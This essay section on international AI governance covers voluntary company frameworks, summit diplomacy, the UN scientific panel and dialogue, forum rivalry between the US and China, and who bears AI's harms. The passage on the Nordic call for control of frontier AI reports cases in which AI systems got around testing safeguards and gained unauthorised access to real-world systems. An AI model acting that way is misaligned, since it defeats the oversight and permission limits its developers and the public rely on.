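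Speed is another advantage. The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to a signature in about a week, while the EU code took ten months and the standards took years. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade told Computer Weekly after the Seoul summit that regulation "has never been able to keep up with innovation". But the accord fits on a page and has no deadline, so it was quick partly because it left out the hard questions. The Seoul commitments are a better example, because they gave companies about nine months to write a framework and most of the original signatories eventually did.

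The best evidence for company drafting is that those frameworks began as voluntary policies and eventually became legal requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI had each adopted one in 2023, and at Seoul the policy became an international promise. A year later the EU code required its signatories to send such frameworks to the AI Office. California's SB 53 then made large developers publish them, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a company's own framework. Lawmakers could require the documents with some confidence because companies had already shown that they could write them.

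This history is evidence against the claim that voluntary promises only delay regulation, at least for frameworks. It also shows a drawback, because a law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives companies a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The companies wrote the first version for their own use, with phrases such as "may consider", and that vagueness can carry over into law.

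Companies have also moved on to proposing laws. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that would build recent and pending state laws into national law. It appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observed that the federal government was still looking for its own approach at the time. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier, so the proposal may reflect a change of mind, or a preference for one national law over many state ones. Legislators can examine the proposal clause by clause, which they could not do with an informal promise.

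Critics at Seoul objected more to companies' bargaining power than to what they had offered. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with medicines, where drug companies supply evidence and advice but a regulator can keep their products off the market. Governments gave regulators that power before detailed standards existed. Under a voluntary system, he told Computer Weekly, companies "have all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away". Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data went further and called the commitments regulatory capture.

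Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop took nearly the opposite view on timing. He was unimpressed by the pledges and noted that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term risks, but he distrusted politicians to regulate a technology they did not understand and thought it should develop further first. Later events favour Davies on leverage. Meta could reject the EU code but was still bound by the AI Act, whereas Microsoft and Amazon left the White House lunch without signing and did not have to explain why.

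## How powerful states shape forums and their results

Governments can refuse to sign a pledge as easily as Microsoft and Amazon did. Large ones can also get what they want by hosting the meeting, keeping a rival off the membership list, or taking the subject to a forum where they expect to do better. Any state can do these things in principle, but a refusal by a small state such as Luxembourg to sign the 2025 Paris statement would have drawn little attention abroad.

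The imbalance of power begins outside the forums. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The US government can also give orders to the leading developers. No AI summit or UN body has ever taken a model off the market, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

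### Hosting the meeting

The French government has made more use of hosting than most governments. A year after the Paris summit, it held the G7 presidency and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI to the leaders' summit at Évian in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. The leaders met the executives over a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The invitation gave Mistral, a French company much smaller than its American competitors, a place beside them that its size alone might not have earned.

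A subject can also drop off the agenda between meetings. In May, on the margins of a G7 ministerial, officials updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which developers describe how they manage risks. At Évian, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the process. The French hosts may not have been responsible for the omission, since any of the seven governments could have objected to a mention, but a scheme with no permanent staff depends on each new presidency to keep it on the agenda.

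Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) defend some of the host's freedom to shape a summit in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo with 30 authors. They think this freedom helped attract heads of government to the early AI summits. They also warn that a host that sets the agenda with little outside input may serve mainly its own national interests, and that later hosts may know less about advanced AI than the British did.

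Other governments clearly see the appeal of hosting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. A host can convene other leaders but cannot make them sign, as the Paris summit had already shown.

### Refusing to sign

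CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, that signed the Paris statement in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons.

BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted a British government spokesperson who said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions about national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords. Neither named a sentence that the government could not accept, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to identify what the government disagreed with. The government pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

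American officials reportedly objected to the summit statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its language about inclusivity and diversity. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada does praise an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" to AI. Vice-President JD Vance also used the summit to warn about China. According to DW, he said that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". President Macron replied in his closing speech, after Vance had left, that he also wanted less red tape but that people would not trust AI without some regulation.

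The French could hardly have satisfied both governments. More detail on global governance might have won over the British, but it would have given the Americans another reason to refuse. The other 61 still adopted the statement, but it lacked the support of the government with authority over most of the leading developers. The refusals also gave the next host a reason to write something the Americans could accept.

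A year later, the American delegation signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration creates no institution and imposes no duty. More than 90 countries and international organisations eventually endorsed it.

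The earlier drafts are not public, so it is unclear whether the Indian hosts weakened the text to get the American signature. The Indian government disliked binding AI rules for its own reasons, and India joined an American technology partnership, Pax Silica, during the same summit, so the two governments had other things to agree on besides the declaration. The comparison does show that the US government objects to some non-binding texts and accepts others, so the wording matters to it even when nobody can enforce the result.

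### A call without the largest powers

Some governments have stopped waiting for American agreement. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They made three requests:

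- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

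The request for "mandatory" tests is weaker than it sounds because the leaders addressed it to companies, which can later drop any rule they set for themselves. Only a legislature or a regulator can make a test mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law. The third request is bolder than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts, even though "explore" does not commit anyone to building the institution.

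The list of 21 September has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission the next day. Another country may have joined overnight, since the leaders had left the statement open, or one of the counts may be wrong.

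France, the United Kingdom and Japan all signed the Paris Call in November, so they can't have opposed every kind of AI safety pledge. Five of the Paris Call's nine state signatories had also signed the September appeal. Some governments may have signed only one because the Paris Call refers to standards set or recognised by national authorities, whereas the Nordic leaders raised the possibility of an international body. Macron may also have preferred to launch his own pledge.

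The absence of the United States and China matters more for some of the call's requests than for others. Testing rules can work without them, because the EU can set conditions for any model sold in its market, and the Commission signed the call. Verification is much harder, because international inspectors would need access to data centres in the United States and China, and neither government is obliged to grant it.

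### Limiting membership

Governments can also exclude others from a group entirely. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members test models and share research, consisted of nine countries and the European AI Office. The United States, the United Kingdom and Kenya belonged, but China did not. Velasco and colleagues thought the summits would seem less legitimate to China if they relied heavily on the network. The case for narrow membership is that testing involves secrets about weapons and hacking, which governments share only with states they trust.

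The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a better documented case, in which membership rules affected who could watch the drafting. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the convention between 2022 and 2024 with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Sixty-eight organisations from civil society, academia and industry took part as observers.

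In January 2023 the Brussels news outlet Euractiv reported that the committee had moved drafting to a smaller group, open only to states that might join the treaty. The American delegation had asked for this, reportedly because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to non-governmental observers. The observers could still comment on drafts in the full committee, but they could no longer hear governments negotiate a clause, which is when outsiders can most usefully point out how it would affect people.

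Diplomats often negotiate in private, and there is a decent argument for this, since delegates can abandon a bad position more easily when nobody present will publicise the change. The rule excluded companies as well as campaigners, so it was more even-handed than the leaders' day in New Delhi. But it kept out the people most likely to object to what the governments did next.

The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. It applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other private companies' AI, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's main obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect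 national security.

Euractiv again reported that the American delegation was central to the push to leave private companies out of the treaty. The final wording was a compromise that secured the United States' signature. Four months later, Donald Trump returned to the White House with a much more hostile view of international AI rules. The treaty binds a state only once it ratifies, so the other negotiators gave up a uniform rule for companies and got very little that they can now enforce. They could not have known this in early 2024, when accepting the American position seemed necessary to include the country with most of the companies.

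### Moving the subject elsewhere

A government that dislikes how a forum is developing can start another one. China and the United States both did something like this in the summer of 2026, within weeks of the first UN Dialogue.

The Chinese government had objected to Western-led arrangements well before then. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, called for a greater voice for developing countries, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It again treated the UN as the main channel in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

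Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that export controls and "technological blockades" turn AI into a zero-sum contest and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. They propose a framework centred on the UN. They wrote the report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, with contributors including Alibaba, Tencent and China's state telecoms companies. It is not a government text, but it is close to official Chinese thinking. American export controls on chips hit Chinese companies hardest, which gives China an interest in this view. Many developing countries also hold it, for their own reasons.

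On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue closed, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the new organisation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its aims are cooperation, global governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The announcement does not mention voting rules, a budget or any obligations for members.

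Representatives of 29 countries signed that day, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states among the signatories. Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, bringing the total to 36.

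Experts at a discussion run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that no Western countries and few African ones had taken part, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. The lack of published duties supports their point about commitments. They seem to have been wrong about Africa, unless they meant only high-level delegates, because ten of the 29 founders were African. Some of the experts thought that Chinese companies had done more than Chinese diplomats to build other countries' capacity, by releasing open models.

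The American alternative is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Participants at Brookings complained that Pax Silica had no public roadmap. Many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models after the US government held back the release of Fable 5.

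The two governments treated the UN differently while they built these groups. China remained active at the UN and brought the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to its ceremony in Shanghai. The US government sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue but no minister, and the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. Neither government left the UN talks, but both can now use their own groups instead if the talks take a direction they dislike.

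Smaller states also use forums strategically. A government with little weight in any one forum can join several and see which offers it the most. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, became a founding member of the Chinese organisation in July and signed the Nordic call in September. Also in July, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, the chief executive of Salesforce and the head of the ITU launched a commission of about 44 members, which includes leaders of countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Togo as well as executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

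### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, so the United States let both pass. Six months later, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

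The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, she also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the selection as opaque. The panel has no authority over AI and may not even recommend policies, so her criticism of the selection was more reasonable than her objection to ceding authority.

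The UN secretariat had invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies (the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) reviewed them, and Guterres then recommended 40 people, 19 of them women. The criteria were public, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so governments could not reject one candidate without rejecting the other 39. Ukraine, which supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, therefore abstained. Its delegate said the nominee helped to run a leading state-owned bank.

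The vote also showed a limit on American power. The United States has a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, and its objection persuaded almost no other states. It can still withhold money. The General Assembly told the secretariat to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. The panel's named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder.

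### How independent the panel is

Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the talks over the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

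People from those firms make up ten per cent of the panel, which is too few to control it, and without them the panel would know less about frontier models. How the panel handles their interests matters more than their number. They must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term, but the founding resolution does not require the panel to publish the disclosures and has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

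Tucker and colleagues found that the panel's first report included no individual declarations of interest and named donors without giving amounts or conditions. Other scientific bodies vary widely in what they disclose. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues state that the gaps are not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so they are not hostile to the idea of it.

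They also ask whether governments can filter the findings, as they do by approving the IPCC's summary line by line. The United Nations' *FAQ* partly answers this by saying that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". But the same page names the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as coordinator of the panel's secretariat. Oweke reports that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and had wanted to involve more UN agencies. Staff from the ITU and UNESCO take part, so governments got some of what they asked for. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat because the office has its own policy mandate.

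The General Assembly also left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, since governments could not agree on them. The IPCC's rules are set by a meeting of all member states, which slows its work. Its assessments take six to seven years, while the UN panel produced its first report less than five months after its appointment. The looser design is probably right, because climate-style government approval would make an AI report obsolete before it was published. But the panel therefore has to earn trust by publishing its methods, as the British delegate urged on the day of the vote.

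### What the Geneva meeting produced

Accounts of the first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, give different attendance figures. EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The totals may cover different things, such as registrations and actual attendance. By all three counts, far more countries took part than at Bletchley.

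The main product was the co-chairs' summary, which lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that a government could accept without changing any policy. As reproduced by the UN Innovation Network, they are that AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; that divides in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout a system's life; and that governing AI takes cooperation.

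In six months of preparation, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found a similar emphasis in the speeches, where they saw access to AI as the one recurring theme on which states might make real commitments. Delegates had few suggestions for which forum should stop AI from threatening peace and security.

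The choice of forum affects what gets discussed. A meeting of all 193 UN member states will cover different subjects than a meeting of 20 rich ones, because most governments have no frontier developer to regulate but do have citizens without reliable internet. The founding resolution allowed for both subjects, but each government arrived with its own priority, and two days were not enough to choose among them.

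Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for Global Majority governments to steer AI governance, while others found it abstract. They also noted that the Assembly had given the panel a three-year term but had provided for only one more Dialogue, in 2027, so the Dialogues, where the panel presents its reports, could end before the panel's term does.

### Two scientific reports

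Another group of scientists advised governments on AI before the UN panel did. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and two full editions came out before the UN panel finished anything.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa | Yoshua Bengio |
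| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General recommends, the Assembly appoints | The chair recruits the writers; about 30 countries and several international bodies nominate advisers |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
| Administrative support | UN secretariat | UK government |
| Reports so far | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Interim report, May 2024; full reports, January 2025 and February 2026 |
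| Policy recommendations | No | No |

The Safety Report covers a narrower subject than the UN panel but examines frontier AI in more depth. It is weak on input legitimacy, because one government pays for the staff and a group of mostly wealthier states chose the process. The UN panel has the backing of a 117-state vote, and its remit includes jobs, culture and development. Neither has full US support. TIME reported in February 2026 that the US government had declined to back the second Safety Report.

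Tanner and colleagues record that experts saw agreement emerging across forums, partly because the two reports cover many of the same issues, such as disruption to jobs, biological risks and gaps in how developers measure danger. This agreement is less impressive than it would be from two unrelated teams, because Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, and both summarise the same research, much of it from developers. The second report is therefore not an independent check for a government that doubts the first.

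### A small club or everyone

Supporters of a small club usually argue that fewer governments can agree on more. Velasco and colleagues make this argument about advanced AI, and add that a universal summit would duplicate the UN. The texts governments have produced so far allow a rough test of whether smaller groups do agree on more.

| Text | States behind it | United States and China | Strongest element |
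|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 governments | Both | Promise to cooperate on frontier risks |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Drafted by 57 states and the EU | United States only | Binding duties, with a choice of measures for private companies |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | China only | Shared principles |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Both | Voluntary measures |
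| Nordic call, September 2026 | 20 or 21 countries and the Commission | Neither | Mandatory testing and a possible international body |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states | Neither | Compliance with national safety standards |

A forum's size explains less than the argument predicts. Neither the small Bletchley summit nor the large New Delhi summit produced a binding text, and nearly 60 governments drafted the only treaty. Whether the United States and China both took part seems to matter more. The two texts that both endorsed contain no firm duties, while the two that neither signed contain the most demanding terms. Six texts are too few to prove a rule, and governments that want strict rules naturally turn to each other first. Still, a small club that includes both countries would face the same obstacle as a large one.

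Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI and have a fixed core of members, with the leading AI companies present, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and admit a much wider group of countries. The memo lists 16 likely members of Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

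No African or Latin American country is on the list, while the EU and its member states have six of the 16 places. The suggested criteria are a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of expert talent, and "established or developing regulatory frameworks". These criteria favor different countries. The United States and China together have about 90% of total computing power, so a club based on that alone would have only two members. Brazil, whose legislators have worked on an AI bill for years, has at least as good a claim as Australia on regulation. Kenya already belongs to the network of safety institutes, where Italy and Spain do not have their own seats.

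Someone therefore has to decide which criterion counts, and the memo does not specify who. It does give Track 1 members control of the steering committee, the choice of hosts and the Track 1 agenda. The first members would presumably also review the criteria, and each would have a reason to keep the ones it meets. Hosting would rotate between regions, but only Track 1 countries could bid, and Africa and Latin America would have none. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit, would not have qualified either.

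The memo calls for clear criteria to avoid an impression of bias, and says the series should reflect the needs of the Global Majority. Two of its 30 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would gain a place in Track 1, though the memo says that not every author agrees with every recommendation. There is also a sound reason for some kind of inner group, because discussing a dangerous capability with 193 delegations could easily publicise it.

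The memo attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer partly to its clear scope. Its membership rule is just as relevant. The protocol began in 1987 with about two dozen countries, but any state could join if it accepted the duties, and eventually every state did. An AI club built this way would avoid the argument over who qualifies, but it would need duties that its members were willing to accept. The New Delhi declaration, the only summit declaration the Trump administration has endorsed, contains no duties.

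## Who bears AI's harms and whose harms are discussed

No African country would belong to the inner group that the Oxford policy memo proposed, yet Kenyans label data and screen violent images for some of the companies whose products the group would discuss. Critics of the AI summits think that this gap between who takes part and who gets hurt distorts what governments talk about. Their argument has four steps:

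1. AI's gains go mainly to the companies that build it, their investors and well-off users, while many of its harms fall on other people.
2. Those other people are seldom present when governments discuss AI.
3. Attendees find it easier to recognise dangers that could reach them, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack, than the loss of a welfare payment.
4. The forum therefore spends its time on the dangers its guests recognise, and the rest continue.

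Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts wrote an open letter to Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. Two campaign groups and the TUC, the British trade union federation, coordinated it, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Consumers International and union confederations with tens of millions of members. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and focused too much on speculation about remote risks. Their examples of people affected were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers judged by their postcode and people living under biometric surveillance. They argued that solving present problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss.

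Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave the best-known version of the argument at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) called AI-made bioweapons and large cyberattacks profound threats that demanded global action. She then described an older man whose health plan drops him because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" This stretches the word, since an existential risk normally means a threat to humanity as a whole, but she had a fair point about who had defined "safety". She asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

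Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute raised the argument at the leaders' meeting the next day. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023) is mostly about the concentration of data, computing power and money in a few companies. She asked "safety for whom?" in a written reaction to the companies' testing promises, and also asked what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on jobs and privacy.

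Amnesty International has made similar criticisms of two summits. In *Artificial Intelligence Summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), it pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters the week before the Bletchley summit. After the New Delhi summit, it complained in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) that world leaders had praised India's technology while the human rights concerns the technology raised were "papered over".

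In an essay a month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute extended the argument to whole countries. It argued that the Global Majority supplies data workers and minerals, and increasingly land, water and electricity for data centres, with little transparency about who bears the burdens and who benefits.

The guest lists and speaker counts are decent evidence that the people affected are rarely present. But these critics are campaigners, and they mostly offer examples of harm, which cannot show how AI's harms are distributed. There is better evidence for four harms.

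### Data work

AI developers need people to label images, rate a model's answers and filter out violent or sexual material. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 people who do this work in Kenya. They sent out ten questions in December 2025 through a messaging channel that a local data workers' collective organised.

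The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a Kenyan average of $540. Two-thirds of the respondents (89) had seen graphic content at work, and 60 saw it every day. Those who saw more of it did not earn more, even among workers with similar hours and experience. More than half (79) said they had worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI. Some of them may have meant that they worked on OpenAI's data through an outsourcing firm, but the ten-question form could not distinguish this from direct employment.

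*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) found data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and identified 17 major firms that organise this outsourced work, mostly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers who answered the questionnaire reported short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages.

The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because they share a co-author, Mophat Okinyi, a former data labeller with a post in the African Content Moderators Union. Wilson and colleagues also recruited participants through a workers' collective, whose members may have more complaints than other workers. Neither sample can show what a typical African data worker earns.

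The national average is also a high standard for comparison. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34, so many respondents may be better off with the job than without it. This does not refute the critics' claim, because a worker can gain a little from AI and still suffer harm that the product's users never see.

### Decisions about welfare and policing

Amnesty International's main Indian example is an automated system in the state of Telangana. In 2024, Amnesty documented that the system had shut thousands of people out of food, income and housing support. That figure is imprecise and doesn't show what share of the system's decisions were wrong.

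From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with the income they had reported each fortnight as a possible debt. Someone who worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six could therefore get a bill.

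A federal judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had expected to gain from the scheme but had to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay compensation. Until then, people on low incomes had borne the cost of its mistake.

Robodebt relied on simple averaging, so a summit on frontier AI could have ignored it with some justification. Australian courts and a royal commission eventually dealt with it, which supports leaving such cases to national institutions. But that approach works only where people can take a case to court, and even in Australia it took years.

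Wrongful arrests are harder to count than wrongful debts, because somebody has to discover that a facial recognition match led the police to the wrong person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms for this kind of error. Many wrongly matched African American and Asian faces more often than white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no gap, so a police force can avoid much of this harm by choosing its software carefully.

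### Data centres and their neighbours

The clearest measurement of what data centres cost other people comes from the eastern United States, where PJM runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to be available in a future year, and customers pay for those promises through their bills. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction without the demand from data centres and found that this demand accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total.

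That is roughly $140 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. Power plant owners gained, as did data centre companies, which shared the cost of their demand with everyone else on the grid. Towns that host data centres can tax them, but a household two states away pays more and gets none of the tax. The figure covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or run ordinary websites, so AI accounts for only part of it.

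This example also complicates the idea that rich countries gain from AI and poor ones lose. Wilson and colleagues report that the United States will probably account for more than half of the world's investment in data centres over the next five years, and that most of the rest is concentrated in Western Europe, China, Australia and Canada. Residents of these places therefore bear most of the local harms.

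Critics sometimes object both that the Global Majority has too few data centres and that it is getting too many. These complaints are compatible if the issue is who owns the data centres and who can use their computing power. A village next to a foreign company's data centre may lose water without gaining access to AI. Reuters' *Modi wants India to power the AI age. Residents are pushing back* (2026) reports that the conflict has reached India.

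### Languages

Wilson and colleagues also compared each language's share of the data in public AI datasets with its share of the world's speakers. They used information on about 554,000 datasets from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. English made up 57% of the data by volume but has 18% of the speakers. Datasets that mix English with other languages made up another 30%. Of the 7,934 languages in the datasets, 96% appeared only in multilingual collections.

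Only about a tenth of the datasets had language labels, and large developers also train on private data that outsiders cannot inspect. The study's measure of how much data exists is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model works for a Yoruba speaker.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English but 62% in Telugu, the main language of Telangana, on a translated multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Two years later, GPT-5 scored around 90% in most of the languages tested and around 80% in Yoruba. The gap has narrowed quickly, which suggests that better models help speakers of smaller languages even when those speakers have no say in how developers build the models. Exam scores do not show whether a model's safeguards or its understanding of local life have improved as much.

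Pidoux and colleagues describe a related unfairness in social media. Platforms hire Africans to moderate posts, mainly for English-speaking markets, but spend little or nothing on moderating posts in many of the workers' own languages.

The four cases support the claim that AI's harms often fall on people who gain little from it and have little influence. Those people include Australians on benefits and Americans who pay electric bills, so the cases don't support a simple division between the Global North and South.

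### Harm that would reach everyone

People who worry most about catastrophic risk can accept these criticisms and still defend the Bletchley agenda. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody could control, would harm data workers in Nairobi as well as the shareholders of the companies they work for. Most of the people at risk cannot vote in the countries that regulate the leading developers, and future generations cannot vote at all. They would share the risk but receive little of the profit. That is seriously unfair by the critics' own standard, and an international forum is a sensible place to raise it.

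The case also rests on the potential size of the harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. Even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, a 0.05% chance of killing 8 billion people would amount to 4 million expected deaths, far more than any present harm from AI.

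This calculation is weak because nobody can check the 5%, whereas the Australian court could count the people Robodebt had billed. An official who multiplies a guess by 8 billion can justify almost any priority. But ignoring a danger until it can be measured accurately is also risky, especially if that would only be possible after a disaster.

In 2023 a Nature editorial called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises that editorial and asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks. Events have since weakened the editorial's case. The AI incidents that the leaders of Norway and Finland cited in their September 2026 appeal were far short of extinction, but they gave governments actual failures of control to investigate.

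A catastrophe that reached everyone might still hurt some people much more than others. Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines, and they would probably also be quicker to protect themselves from an engineered disease. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that existential risks deserve attention, but that people should question wealthy parties in the Global North who rank them first. It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya before chatbots existed, and says such disruption is likely to do more damage in the Global South.

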